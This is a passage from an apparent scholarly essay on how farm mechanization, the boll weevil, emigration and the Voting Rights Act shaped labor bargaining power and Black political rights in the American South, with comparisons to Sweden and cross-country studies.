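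The dates in the table do not fit this account perfectly. Congress brought farm workers into Social Security in 1950, 1954 and 1956, before the mechanical picker was widespread, and Kousser complains that Alston and Ferrie mention these votes without explaining them. One possible reply is that a pension at 65 does little to help a 30-year-old farm worker refuse work. Unemployment insurance would have helped much more, and Congress kept most farm workers out of that until the 1970s. But by that reasoning old-age insurance was no great threat in 1935 either, and southerners still wanted to keep farm workers out of it.

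The growth of the welfare state in the 1960s also has other possible explanations. Nearly 40 percent of Black adults in the South had registered to vote even before the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Southern cities and suburbs were growing, millions of Black southerners had moved to places where they could vote, and members of Congress had to consider more than the interests of cotton planters. Kousser wants evidence from members' own speeches or papers. Collins, who likes the book, accepts that paternalism is hard to measure and that strong statistical evidence is hard to provide. Comparing members from districts that mechanized early with those from districts that mechanized late would be a better test than the national sequence of events. For now, the mechanical cotton picker is a plausible reason why planters fought welfare programs less hard, but Alston and Ferrie have not shown that it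 was the main reason the welfare state grew.

### Tractors and democracy across countries

Samuels and Thomson tested a general form of the argument. They compared each country's tractors per hectare of arable land with its level of democracy five years later, using data from 1930 to 2009, mostly after 1960. Their main measure of democracy was Polity, which rates elections and limits on the executive, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between, say, Sweden and Egypt do not affect the result.

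In Samuels and Thomson's analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of tractors per hectare, or roughly ten times as many tractors, is associated with a democracy score 16 points higher. Increases that large did happen, but not quickly. Even in Japan, which mechanized unusually fast, the number of tractors rose only sixfold in the 1960s, from 500,000 to 3 million.

The link shrinks by about 40 percent once Samuels and Thomson account for income per head and for how democratic the neighboring countries are. Tractors and democracy both spread around the world in the late twentieth century, so any global event that favored democracy, such as the end of the Cold War, could make tractors look important. Samuels and Thomson therefore added year effects, which remove whatever all countries had in common in a given year. The link then falls to about 8 points, half its original size.

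Samuels and Thomson also tried two measures of democracy from the V-Dem project, one centered on elections and the other adding civil liberties and independent courts. They report in their appendix that, with year effects, the link on both measures is 0.12 of a standard deviation, about half the 0.22 on Polity, with a margin of error that includes zero. The evidence for a link is therefore moderate on Polity and weak on the V-Dem measures.

 

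Samuels and Thomson present this evidence as a check on the argument's plausibility and do not claim to have shown that tractors cause democracy. They considered using an instrumental variable, as Caprettini and Voth did with soil, but decided against it because terrain, climate and soil probably affect democracy in other ways too.

If tractors help democracy by making landowners less dependent on landless workers, then controlling for that dependence should remove much of the tractors' estimated effect. When Samuels and Thomson added a direct measure of dependence for the 70 countries with data, the estimate fell only from 0.44 to 0.40 of a standard deviation. They take the fall as support for their argument, but nine-tenths of the link between tractors and democracy remains unexplained. Either the measure of dependence is crude or tractors partly reflect something else, such as general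 modernization.

### Landowners who changed sides while they still needed workers

Albertus measured dependence by estimating the share of families in each country that worked in farming without owning land or having a secure claim to it. This share ranges from 0.1 percent in the United States in the early 2000s to 73.2 percent in Iraq in the early 1950s. His results partly support Moore. After allowing for country and year effects, a fall of 10 percentage points in the share is associated with a rise of about 5 points on the Polity scale.

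Democracies with many dependent farm workers were more likely to collapse before 1974, but not afterward. After 1974, dictatorships with many such workers also became somewhat more likely to turn into democracies. Albertus finds much the same pattern with almost any dividing year from 1968 to 1980.

Mechanization can't explain this, because these landowners still relied on landless labor. Albertus argues that they had come to fear dictators. Governments that redistribute land are more often dictatorships than democracies, and in the 1960s and early 1970s governments in Cuba, Peru and Vietnam destroyed their landowning classes. Guerrilla wars also made repression harder to sustain. In El Salvador, years of insurgency convinced much of the economic elite that a democratic compromise would hurt them less than continued fighting.

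Albertus compared three possible reasons for the change. Openness to foreign finance, which would let landowners move their wealth abroad, made no measurable difference. Dictatorships with many dependent farm workers were more likely to become democracies during civil conflict, and the resulting democracies lasted longer. Democracies also tended to last longer when neighboring countries had land reform. Albertus thinks these reforms also encouraged landowners to accept democracy, but the estimate of that effect is very imprecise.

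Samuels and Thomson put Albertus's explanations into their own model and found that only tractors mattered. That comparison favors tractors because it leaves out year effects, which weaken the estimated effect of tractors, and because it predicts a country's level of democracy, whereas Albertus was mainly explaining when regimes changed. The two accounts are compatible, since tractors could have changed landowners' politics where farms mechanized, and fear could have done so where people still picked the crop by hand.

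A shortage of workers could have a similar effect. In Prussia before the First World War, landowners had more difficulty controlling voters where labor was scarce, and landowners in those areas were more likely to support a secret ballot.

Landowners who accepted democracy for fear of losing their land also tried to shape it. Albertus finds that democracies with more dependent farm workers were more likely to keep a constitution written under a dictatorship, less likely to let voters elect local governments directly, and more protective of property. In Colombia's 1958 transition, landowners helped secure a system that left towns with little power of their own and gave rural areas extra seats in the lower house, which landowners could use to block land redistribution.

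### What happened to the workers

Samuels and Thomson think mechanization led landowners to stop fighting democracy without turning them into democrats. They quote the political scientist Robert Mickey, who wrote that mechanization "attenuated the ferocity" of southern planters' opposition to Black people's rights. In their view, the loss of this powerful opponent gave others who wanted democracy a better chance. They also say that landowners had less to fear from farm workers because mechanization had left the workers much weaker.

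*Weapons of the Weak* (1985), by the anthropologist James Scott, describes this change in a Malaysian rice village. Machines harvested none of the rice in 1970 and more than 80 percent by 1980. Landowners who no longer needed a crew at harvest time paid their remaining workers less up front and stopped giving them a midday meal. They also did away with the gifts and shared feast at the end of the harvest, and pushed tenants off land to farm it more profitably themselves. Landowners had less control over villagers but also helped them less, and the lost help could easily matter more to a poor family than the added freedom.

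People who have lost farm work can still try to take land. *The Green Revolution is Not Always Bloodless*, a study of Brazil that Samuels presented in 2024, links tractors to land invasions, in which landless people occupy a property and claim it. Municipalities with more tractors had more invasions, even after allowing for rainfall, unequal landholding and nearby land reforms. The study uses terrain ruggedness as an instrumental variable because tractors work badly on steep ground. But Samuels and Thomson had themselves raised the objection in 2020 that flat land is also better land, and people may invade it for that reason.

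*Agricultural Modernization and Land Conflict* finds that the spread of commercial farming, driven by a market reform and new technology, has increased land conflict in Brazil since the mid-1990s. Rural workers lost jobs, and small farmers lost land they had used informally. The study also suggests that modernization gave the organized landless movement more to gain politically from occupying land.

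A land invasion threatens the owner's property, so it can put pressure even on an owner who doesn't need the invaders' labor. Invasions also give landowners a new reason to care about politics. During the return to democracy in the 1980s, Brazilian landowners organized the most powerful bloc in Congress, which lobbied for stronger property rights and for limits on what reforming local politicians could do.

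## Migration out of mechanizing farm regions

People who lose farm work can also leave. Between 1940 and 1970, more than 4 million Black Americans moved from the South to the North and West, many of them from cotton districts where machines were replacing hand labor. Leaving can increase the political bargaining power of the people who stay, because employers who fear losing more workers have a reason to treat them better. It can also increase the power of those who leave, if they move from a place where they cannot vote to one where they can.

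Workers who stay gain more from others leaving when employers still need many workers. Suppose the plantations in a district need 100 cotton pickers and 120 people there want the work. If 30 leave, the planters are 10 short and must compete for the 90 who remain. But if machines cut the number of pickers needed to 20, those 90 must compete for 20 jobs, and another 71 would have to leave before the planters ran short.

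Migrants' votes in a new place don't depend on their old employers. A sharecropper who moved from Mississippi to Chicago could vote there whether or not any planter still needed their labor. But most people can move only if they expect to earn a living where they are going.

### The boll weevil

The boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, crossed from Mexico into Texas in 1892 and reached most of the cotton South by the early 1920s. It reduced the demand for farm labor without any mechanization, and in the worst years some counties lost most of their crop. It spread short distances at a time, mainly with the wind, so local politics did not affect when it arrived.

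Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith (2020), in *When Coercive Economies Fail*, compared each county before and after the boll weevil arrived, expecting bigger changes where farmers had planted more of their land with cotton in 1890. In the average county, the annual number of lynchings of Black people fell by 0.04, a large drop given that the average over the whole period was also about 0.04, or one lynching every 25 years. The fall became clear only about five years after the insect arrived, and the counties had shown no such trend beforehand. The estimate shrinks by about half after allowing for the possibility that cotton counties were already on a different path from the rest. Towns in the affected counties also put up fewer Confederate monuments.

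Voter registration is harder to study because the county figures come from a single 1959 federal report. Black registration averaged 28 percent, and in a county with a typical dependence on cotton it was about half a percentage point higher for each extra year of exposure to the boll weevil. Feigenbaum and colleagues call their long-run results more speculative because they are based on comparing different counties at one date. Affected counties also had about 10 percent fewer civil rights protests in the 1960s. Feigenbaum and colleagues think that people there had less to protest about, but another possible explanation is that many potential organizers had left.

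They attribute the fall in violence to migration. The weevil made Black families more willing to leave, and planters who wanted to keep them had a reason to restrain white mobs. The Black share of the population fell by about 1.4 percentage points in the average county. Men and women left in similar numbers, so the loss of men, the usual victims, does not alone explain the fall in lynchings. Some of their estimates show no clear fall in the number of Black residents, which weakens the argument a little, although a threat to leave can work even if few people go.

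A rival explanation is that planters who grew less cotton needed less control over workers. Alston and Ferrie argue that mechanization reduced planters' resistance to reform for the same reason. Feigenbaum and colleagues accept that this happened too, but they can't tell from their data how much each cause contributed. Not every kind of coercion declined. Muller and Schrage, whose work Feigenbaum and colleagues cite, found that Black imprisonment rose in Georgia as the boll weevil spread.

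The gains also did not extend to formal politics. Planters could discourage lynching to keep workers without giving them any say in government. Democrats, then the party of white supremacy in the South, won elections in affected counties by slightly wider margins, and these counties' members of Congress became more opposed to civil rights.

Evidence from the boll weevil only partly applies to mechanization. The weevil destroyed part of the crop, but planters still needed people to pick the rest and would lose money if their workers left. Planters with mechanical pickers could let workers leave without that loss. By the late 1960s, some white politicians in Mississippi were glad to see Black residents leave.

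### The Swedes who stayed

Sweden is another test of whether emigration helps the people who stay. About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. That was a quarter of the average population over the period.

*Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2016) compares Swedish municipalities that lost many people to emigration with others that lost few. Poor places may have had both more emigration and more radical politics, so Karadja and Prawitz needed a cause of emigration that affected politics in no other way. They used the frosts that ruined harvests between 1864 and 1867, which pushed more people abroad from places near one of the two main emigration ports. They controlled separately for frost and distance to the port, and used only the interaction of the two as their instrumental variable. The early departures led to more emigration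 for decades because emigrants wrote home and sent tickets to relatives. Up to half of later travelers went on prepaid tickets.

Swedish municipalities with more emigration had more members in labor unions and the Social Democratic Party from 1900 on. More of their workers joined the general strike of 1909, and turnout and the left's vote share were higher in the elections of 1911 to 1921. Their local governments also spent more per head on welfare, even before democracy arrived in 1919. Until then, rich residents could have up to 40 votes each in local elections, so poor voters could not have forced the spending through. Karadja and Prawitz think that local elites were making concessions to people who could credibly threaten to leave. Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* gives a similar explanation for the growth of unions. Joining one was risky, and people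 with a relative in America who could find them a job had less to fear from being fired.

Another possibility is that emigrants sent home American ideas. Karadja and Prawitz found no increase in membership in free churches or temperance lodges, both heavily influenced by the United States.

Swedish employers and landowners worried about losing workers. Members of parliament proposed measures against emigration as early as 1869, and when emigration rose again after 1900, landowners complained of a labor shortage. The government appointed a commission to find ways to end emigration. Its 21-volume report, published in 1913, recommended reforms to make ordinary people want to stay rather than restrictions on leaving.

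The statistical evidence is less secure. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change; A Comment* (2022), Per Pettersson-Lidbom argues that the combination of frost and distance is not a clean test, partly because Karadja and Prawitz did not account for people who moved within Sweden. According to his abstract, the results also do not hold up with better control variables, a more suitable measure of emigration, and margins of error that allow for similarities between nearby places (Stockholm University, *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics*, 2022). Karadja and Prawitz had answered an earlier version in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"* (2020), saying that his own proposed test contradicted his argument that emigration was mismeasured. The dispute is about whether emigration had the measured effects on unions and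 voting, and it doesn't cast doubt on the record of what landowners and ministers feared, which is good evidence that emigration put pressure on them.

### Voters in the North

In 1940 a quarter of Black Americans lived outside the South, and by 1970 more than half did. The Black share of the population rose from 8 to 32 percent in Chicago and from 9 to 43 percent in Detroit. Literacy tests, poll taxes and violence kept most Black southerners from voting in 1940, but in the North they could vote as soon as they met the ordinary residence rules.

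Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini (2021), in *Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences*, studied how these arrivals changed politics in 1,263 counties outside the South. Migrants went where they could find jobs, and politics in those places might have been changing anyway, so the study predicted arrivals from older patterns of settlement. The Illinois Central Railroad ran from Mississippi to Chicago, so Chicago already had many residents born in Mississippi, and later migrants followed their relatives. When many people left Mississippi in a given decade, counties with large Mississippi-born communities in 1940 were predicted to receive more of them than counties whose Black residents came from Virginia. The comparison holds the size of each county's 1940 Black population constant and uses only the mix of states those Black residents came from.

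Each additional percentage point in a county's Black population share increased the Democratic share of its congressional vote by about 1.9 points. Outside the South, the Democrats had by then become the party more committed to civil rights. Each additional point also raised the chance of a demonstration organized by the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a nonviolent civil rights group, by 5.7 percentage points.

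Calderon and colleagues argue that the change in the vote was too large for the migrants' votes alone to explain. If 70 percent of the migrants voted Democratic, about three white Republicans must have switched parties for every ten migrants. This calculation depends on assumptions about who voted, and the estimate of 1.9 points is probably too high for the largest cities. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, it would imply a Democratic gain of about 25 points from migration alone. A simple comparison of counties that does not use predicted arrivals gives a smaller effect.

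Other evidence suggests that some white northerners changed their minds. White people joined some of the CORE demonstrations. Calderon and colleagues also searched newspapers in 492 northern and western counties for reports of lynchings in the South between 1940 and 1964. Papers in counties that received more Black migrants were more likely to report a lynching. They found no clear difference for lynchings before 1945, when most of the migrants had yet to arrive. The economist Gunnar Myrdal had predicted in 1944 that such publicity would help Black southerners, because most northerners did not know how bad conditions in the South were.

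Members of Congress also responded to the migration. A discharge petition signed by 218 members could bring a bill to the House floor, bypassing the southern committee chairs. In the 1940s, members whose districts received more Black migrants were more likely to sign petitions for civil rights bills, especially for a law against discrimination in hiring. They also voted more liberally on racial issues, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

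The pattern changed in the 1950s. Districts that received more migrants became more likely to elect a conservative Republican instead of a moderate one, and the average position of their representatives hardly moved. Migration therefore won over some northern politicians but also divided them.

Comparisons between counties can't show how much migration contributed to the passage of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 or the Voting Rights Act of 1965. But Congress passed both laws over the opposition of most southern members, so support from the North was essential. Members of Congress from counties infested by the boll weevil became more opposed to civil rights after the insect arrived, even though violence there had declined. The people who left probably did more to change southern law by voting in Illinois and Michigan than by making planters afraid of losing more workers.

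### Did machines push people out?

The reason people left affected what the workers who stayed could gain. A planter is one worker short if a factory hires a cotton picker away, but evicting a picker doesn't make anyone left on the plantation harder to replace.

The first large movement north began in 1916, when war orders and the end of mass immigration from Europe opened northern jobs to Black workers. Mechanization had little to do with it. Chay and Munshi (2011) report in *Black Mobilization After Emancipation* that over 400,000 Black southerners moved north between 1916 and 1918, more than in the previous 40 years. More than a million had gone by 1930. The boll weevil and racial violence gave people further reasons to leave.

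In the 1930s northern jobs were scarce, and federal policy was a major reason tenants left the land. By 1932 cotton sold for 6 cents a pound, and unsold American cotton had risen from 2.3 million to 9.7 million bales in four years. In 1933 Congress authorized payments to farmers through the Agricultural Adjustment Administration. *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites* (Fligstein 1983) explains how these payments hurt tenants. Under the rules, sharecroppers were entitled to part of the payment, and landowners were supposed to keep their tenants. But the money went to the landowner, and a tenant who felt cheated had to complain to a local committee, usually made up of the county's farm agent and other planters. Many landowners kept the money, evicted tenants or turned them into day laborers.

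Tenants in Arkansas formed the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union in 1934 to resist displacement. The next year, some officials at the Agricultural Adjustment Administration tried to enforce a rule against displacing tenants. The agency's head, Chester Davis, threatened to resign unless those officials were removed. Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace forced them out because President Roosevelt needed the votes of cotton-state senators. The dispute ended quickly because the planters had influence in Congress and most of their tenants could not vote.

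Fligstein studied 741 cotton counties in the 1930s. On average, the number of Black tenants fell by 33 percent, and net Black out-migration equaled about 9 percent of the 1930 Black population. The number of white tenants fell by 12 percent, but white departures and arrivals almost balanced. Where federal payments were one standard deviation above average, net Black out-migration was about 0.6 standard deviations higher. The comparable figure for growth in the number of tractors was less than 0.1.

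Fligstein's comparison of tractors with federal payments probably makes tractors look like a smaller cause of migration than they were, because landowners used some of the payments to buy tractors. He also measured payments by the total dollars each county received. Counties that grew a lot of cotton got more money, and they may have lost people for other reasons, such as the collapse in the price of cotton. He did not test the effect of northern wages in this article.

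For the years after 1948, when International Harvester began selling mechanical cotton pickers commercially, the debate is about why hand picking declined. The economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev examined 1930 to 1964 and concluded that higher factory wages caused 79 percent of the decline and cheaper machines 21 percent. Donald Holley later used a similar method for 1949 to 1964 and attributed 60 percent to wages and 40 percent to machines.

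Grove and Heinicke (2003) argue in *Better Opportunities or Worse?* that both studies addressed too narrow a question. Peterson and Kislev's percentages are shares of the combined effect of wages and machines, and leave out everything else that was happening to cotton. Their period also includes the war years, when farms really were short of workers, and they had to estimate the price of machine picking for the nearly two decades before farmers could buy a machine.

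Falling pay is the simplest argument against the idea that better jobs drew most pickers out of the cotton fields. The real rate for picking 100 pounds of cotton fell by 31 percent between 1949 and 1964, twice as fast as the price of cotton. If better jobs had been the main cause, planters would have had to pay the remaining pickers more. Since pay fell, planters' need for pickers must have been shrinking faster than the supply.

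Grove and Heinicke estimated supply and demand for hand picking in twelve states to find out why it declined. In three of their four main versions, cheaper machines explain between 47 and 65 percent of the decline, and higher wages elsewhere explain 4 percent or less. The fourth version follows Peterson and Kislev in assuming that yield per acre has no effect on how many pickers farmers want. In that version, machines explain 10 percent and higher wages elsewhere explain 26 percent. This reproduces the earlier finding that wages mattered about three times as much as machines, but the two causes together explain only 36 percent of the decline.

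Federal policy also mattered. The Soil Bank program paid farmers to plant grass on cotton land from 1956 to 1958 and in 1964. It took 4.9 million acres out of cotton in 1958. In the program's years, hand picking declined more than one and a half times as fast as usual.

| Study | Years | What it explains | Share due to machines | Share due to better pay elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fligstein | 1930–1940 | Migration from cotton counties | Small | Not tested |
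| Peterson and Kislev | 1930–1964 | Decline of hand picking | 21 percent of the two causes combined | 79 percent of the two causes combined |
| Holley | 1949–1964 | Decline of hand picking | 40 percent of the two causes combined | 60 percent of the two causes combined |
| Grove and Heinicke | 1949–1964 | Decline of hand picking | 47 to 65 percent of the whole decline; 10 percent in one version | 4 percent or less; 26 percent in one version |

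Rising cotton yields offset part of the decline in picking work by creating more to pick. After allowing for that, the causes Grove and Heinicke measured, apart from the Soil Bank, explain less than half of the decline. Wages outside farming also rose in step with yields, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

The threat of mechanization alone may also have lowered pay. In the southeastern states, picking a pound of cotton by hand cost 10.7 cents in 1949 and 8.4 cents in 1958, adjusted for inflation. Picking it by machine there still cost 10.1 cents, and few farmers did so. This fits the wage example, in which a machine can cut pay before anyone buys it, but the Soil Bank and falling cotton prices would have cut pay too.

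Some pickers lost their work to machines and stayed. Others left before any machine arrived, or for reasons such as schools and violence that had little to do with the harvest. In one study, Heinicke attributes at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s to the mechanical cotton picker alone.

The evidence suggests that the main causes of migration changed over time. Jobs elsewhere drew people away during the two world wars. In the 1930s, federal payments gave landowners a reason to evict tenants and the cash to replace some of them with tractors. Demand for pickers collapsed from about 1950, and machines were probably the largest single cause. Workers' threat to leave was therefore strongest in wartime, before machines replaced pickers, and had lost most of its force against planters by the 1960s.

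### The people who could not leave

Most migrants relied on people from home to help them find a room and a job. Chay and Munshi found that such networks formed only in some parts of the South. Where plantation crops took up a large share of the land, Black families lived close together and could build strong ties. Above a certain share, migration between 1916 and 1930 rose steeply as that share increased. Below that level, migration was unrelated to the crop share, and people left with little support. In Mississippi, where records show each migrant's destination, people from the heavily planted counties were also more likely to end up in the same few cities, as one would expect if they followed each other.

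Black voters had organized most successfully in these same counties in the 1870s and 1880s, before southern states took away their votes. Chay and Munshi conclude that the same social ties helped people vote together and leave together. If so, people who lacked the means to protest often lacked the means to leave.

After 1949, people with the least schooling were the most likely to stay behind. Grove and Heinicke suggest that many displaced pickers drifted into small towns near the plantations or moved much later, and that this helps explain why the old cotton belt still has some of the deepest rural poverty in the country. Federal money had helped develop the system of machines and chemicals that replaced them. Some people asked Congress to pay for retraining or moving displaced farm workers. It did not, though it later set up a similar program for people who lost jobs to imports.

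Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked on a cotton farm, said of the arrival of the mechanical pickers, "That was the time we was told to leave the farm."

### When the cities stopped hiring

The migrants who reached northern cities after the war found a shrinking number of factory jobs. Detroit lost more than 100,000 manufacturing jobs between the late 1940s and the early 1960s, as carmakers automated their plants and moved production to the suburbs and other states. White residents were also moving to the suburbs, partly to avoid Black neighbors. City finances worsened, and the gap between Black and white unemployment widened.

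The availability of jobs affected whether migrants found political allies. Calderon and colleagues estimated labor demand in each county from its mix of industries in 1940 and each industry's later national growth. Black migration led to more CORE demonstrations where labor demand was strong, but made them less likely where it was weak. Migration's effect on the Democratic vote also disappeared in the 1950s, a decade of recessions, and returned in the 1960s. Industrial unions such as the United Automobile Workers supported civil rights and recruited Black members, but white workers had less reason to welcome newcomers who might compete with them for a shrinking number of jobs.

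White residents who supported civil rights in the South often avoided integrated neighborhoods and schools at home. Migration led to more CORE demonstrations only in counties that were already highly segregated in 1940, and those counties also created more separate school districts.

Migration therefore helps displaced workers only if employers elsewhere still need workers. In the wage example, if machines cut the other employer's offer from 40 to 20, the worker threatened with a machine costing 70 earns 45 instead of 55, even though nothing has changed at the worker's own job. A threat to leave is weaker for the same reason. People who can't expect to find work in a place where they could vote mostly won't move there unless relatives or public benefits can support them.

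The destination country can also restrict immigration. Mass emigration from Sweden ended in the 1920s, when the United States set immigration quotas. By then Swedish workers had strong unions and the vote, and they kept both after they could no longer threaten to emigrate. Black residents of Detroit also kept their votes when the car plants cut jobs.

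## The vote when the work had gone

When the Voting Rights Act became law in August 1965, planters in the Mississippi Delta were replacing the last of their hand pickers with machines. In the cotton counties of Mississippi, Alabama and Louisiana, most Black adults gained real access to the vote just as planters stopped needing their labor.

The bargaining power of those votes depended on how closely other voters were divided. Suppose a county has 70 white voters and 30 Black voters. If the white voters split 40 to 30 between two candidates, the one who is behind can win with 21 of the 30 Black votes and has a reason to offer something for them. If the white voters split 60 to 10, all 30 Black votes together can't change the result, and neither candidate has to offer anything.

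### Registration after 1965

Southern registrars graded literacy tests as they liked. In 1958 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights heard 33 Black people in Alabama complain that they could not vote. Cascio and Washington (2012) point out in *Valuing the Vote* that 26 of them had finished high school and ten had college degrees.

The Act banned the tests in the southern states that still used them and let the federal government send examiners to list voters where local officials refused. It also required these states to get approval from the Justice Department or a federal court before changing any election rule, a step known as preclearance. The figures below come from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Political Participation* (1968).

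| State | Black adults registered before the Act | Black adults registered by autumn 1967 | Black officeholders, February 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 19.3 percent | 51.6 percent | 24 |
| Louisiana | 31.6 percent | 58.9 percent | 37 |
| Mississippi | 6.7 percent | 59.8 percent | 29 |

The second Mississippi figure is partly a guess, because officials had not recorded the race of about 176,000 registered voters, and the Commission assumed that three-quarters of those who had signed up since the Act were Black. Counting only voters of known race gives 41.1 percent, which is still a sixfold increase in about three years.

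Federal examiners listed about 158,000 people in 58 counties, while local registrars signed up an estimated 416,000 Black voters across the South by May 1967. Many officials evidently preferred to register Black voters themselves than to have Washington do it. In 1965 Mississippi's governor, Paul Johnson, campaigned for easier state registration rules, telling crowds that he would rather leave the job to the state's own registrars than to "federal snoopers in every county," according to Time's *A Vote for Reason*.

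### A strike that planters could ignore

In January 1965, cotton workers in the Delta town of Shaw began organizing what became the Mississippi Freedom Labor Union. They earned about 30 cents an hour and wanted $1.25, then the federal minimum wage for most other workers. SNCC Digital Gateway's *Mississippi Freedom Labor Union founded*, a history by the civil rights group whose organizers encouraged them, puts the union's peak at 1,350 members, with about 350 on strike. Rapp (1965), in *Revolt in the Delta*, adds that the strikers wanted an eight-hour day, which would have meant $10 a day instead of $3.50.

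Many of the strikers weeded cotton with hoes, a job that chemicals were about to replace. Near the village of Tribbett, a planter named A. L. Andrews evicted the families who rented from him, and neighboring planters lent him workers to hoe his fields. About 80 families across the Delta lost their homes for striking. Some lived for months in a tent camp they called Strike City. The union soon used up its $15,000 strike fund.

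By September the members were divided over whether to strike again at picking time. In the Mississippi Freedom Labor Union's *Minutes of Statewide Meeting* (1965), a woman from Sidon said the workers there could not agree because "the people don't want to suffer." The idea had meanwhile spread to Tennessee, where a new union elected a tractor driver as chairman and his employer fired him the same day, according to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Tennessee Freedom Labor Union*.

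The members then turned to the federal government. In January 1966 about 70 people occupied a barracks at the disused Greenville Air Force base to demand aid, until military police removed them. At the September meeting the members had also discussed lobbying in the North for minimum wage bills. Later in 1966 Congress extended the minimum wage to large farms for the first time, at $1 an hour from February 1967, rising in steps to $1.30 in 1969. The strikes may have brought the issue some publicity, but Mississippi's own members of Congress did not depend on these workers' votes. Northern Democrats and national unions probably did much more to pass the law.

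At $1 an hour, an eight-hour day cost a planter $8, more than twice what the strikers had earned. In the wage example, an employer buys a machine that costs 70 when the law sets the wage at 80. Planters were already switching to weedkillers, so the law probably sped up a change that was coming anyway. It helped only the workers who kept their jobs, by raising their pay.

### Welfare that encouraged people to leave

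The historian Greta de Jong argues in *Who Lost the War on Poverty?* (2016) that southern political leaders restricted access to welfare and did little about unemployment, hoping that displaced workers would move away and that Black voting strength would fall. *The Man Don't Need Me Anymore*, a chapter of her book *You Can't Eat Freedom*, describes a further motive among wealthy white families, since people who left could not ask for support from those who had profited from their labor. She estimates that these policies had forced hundreds of thousands of Black people out of the region by the mid-1960s.

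Many Delta counties in these years replaced free surplus food with food stamps. Families had to buy the stamps, and people who had just lost their wages often had no cash.

De Jong's account seems to conflict with Alston and Ferrie's argument that planters stopped resisting public welfare once machines had replaced their workers, but they can both be right if they describe different levels of government. Southerners in Congress had less reason to block a program that Washington paid for, while county and state officials still controlled who received welfare. The Voting Rights Act also gave those officials a new reason to restrict aid, because they saw Black families on welfare as potential voters who had stayed in the county.

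It is hard to prove that this was the motive for Mississippi's relief policy. A desire for low taxes and contempt for the poor would have produced much the same policy, and the state had paid little welfare long before Black people could vote. But legislators openly discussed the Black vote while rewriting the election laws in 1966, so it probably came up when they discussed relief too.

Federal antipoverty money helped some people stay. The Tufts-Delta Health Center in Mississippi trained former farm workers as nurses, nutritionists and administrators. Residents who advised the center started a cooperative vegetable farm, and its staff encouraged patients to get involved in politics. *The Freedom Labor Union*, a historical study of the cotton workers' campaign, describes how the union's members also tried to influence the way officials ran local antipoverty programs. De Jong thinks that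 local leaders fought these programs largely because they worked. The programs paid poor people without going through a planter or a county welfare office, so local leaders could no longer use hunger to make them leave.

### Rules that made the new votes count for less

Officials could also weaken Black residents' votes without removing them from the rolls, for example by replacing district elections with countywide ones. Suppose a county has five districts of 1,000 voters each, with 700 Black voters in each of two districts and 200 in each of the other three. Black voters are 40 percent of the county's voters. If people vote by race, Black voters choose two of the five county board members when each district elects its own, but none when the whole county votes on every seat.

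Until 1966 each Mississippi county elected its board of supervisors by district, much as in this example. In May 1966 the legislature let any board switch to countywide elections, and Adams and Forrest counties did so that autumn. Nearly all the bill's state House sponsors came from counties where Black voters could have won at least one seat. The bill was one of 12 election measures that Mississippi passed that year. Another, a constitutional amendment, let the legislature merge counties without their voters' consent. The state senate had shelved that proposal, but a senator revived it the day after his county voted for a Black candidate in a U.S. Senate primary. One opponent complained that his colleagues were ready to "disrupt our entire institutions" over a few Black votes.

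The legislature also redrew Mississippi's five congressional districts. The Delta, where most of the state's Black residents lived, had mostly been in one district, and the new map divided it among three. Black people made up 43 percent of the state's population but were not a majority of voting-age residents in any of the new districts.

Officials in Alabama did the same with party offices. In Barbour County, six Black candidates qualified to run for the Democratic Party's executive committee. Sixteen days later, the committee replaced district elections with a countywide vote, and all six lost. The committee said it wanted districts of equal population, but a federal judge called this "nothing more than a sham." A federal court also struck down a new map for the state's lower house. The map joined mainly Black Macon County to two mainly white counties, and the judges found that its only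 purpose was to keep Black candidates out.

Some counties had Black majorities too large for redistricting to dilute. In Holmes County, Mississippi, Black adults outnumbered white adults by two to one, yet only 20 were registered to vote before the Act. By the end of 1967, 5,844 had registered. Twelve Black candidates ran that year and only two won, though one of them became the first Black member of the state legislature in almost a century. The Commission collected reports that white people had threatened Black candidates and voters with violence or the loss of work. Planters who no longer needed a family in the fields could still evict it from a house they owned.

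In a case involving Mississippi's countywide elections, the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that states covered by the Voting Rights Act also needed federal approval for such changes. This requirement, called preclearance, became a serious obstacle to new schemes, but the old ones took longer to undo. Ten years after the Act, only 4 of Mississippi's 174 legislators were Black, according to the ACLU of Mississippi. Lawyers for Black voters sued for 14 years before courts imposed smaller districts that each elected one member. At the next election, in 1979, the number of Black legislators rose from 6 to 17, according to *Changing Politics in Mississippi* (Southern Changes, 1979). They then held a tenth of the seats in a state where more than a third of the people were Black.

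### What the vote won from white politicians

Black voters gained state money for their communities long before they had many representatives. Cascio and Washington studied the money that southern states passed to local governments, nearly three-quarters of it for schools. Seven southern states had literacy tests until the Voting Rights Act banned them in 1965, and four (Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas) did not. If the tests had held down spending on Black communities, counties with larger Black populations should have gained more after 1965 in the seven states than in the four.

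In presidential elections from 1952 to 1964, turnout fell as a county's Black population share rose, and it fell more steeply in states with literacy tests than in other states. The difference in steepness was nearly constant across these elections. It disappeared in 1968, the first presidential election after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and had not returned by 1980.

State money followed more slowly. Between the late 1950s and about 1980, each additional 10 percentage points of Black population share was associated with 4.3 percent more growth in state aid per resident in the literacy test states than in the others. The figure rises to about 5 percent after adjusting for child poverty, which affected how much federal school money a county got. By the lower estimate, a county that was half Black gained about 17 percent relative to one that was a tenth Black. Cascio and Washington put the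 average county's gain at 12.4 percent, and a later version of the study raised this to 16.4 percent, as Salon's *How the Prison Industrial Complex Is Corrupting American Elections* (2015) reported. The share of Black teenagers in school also rose in the counties that gained.

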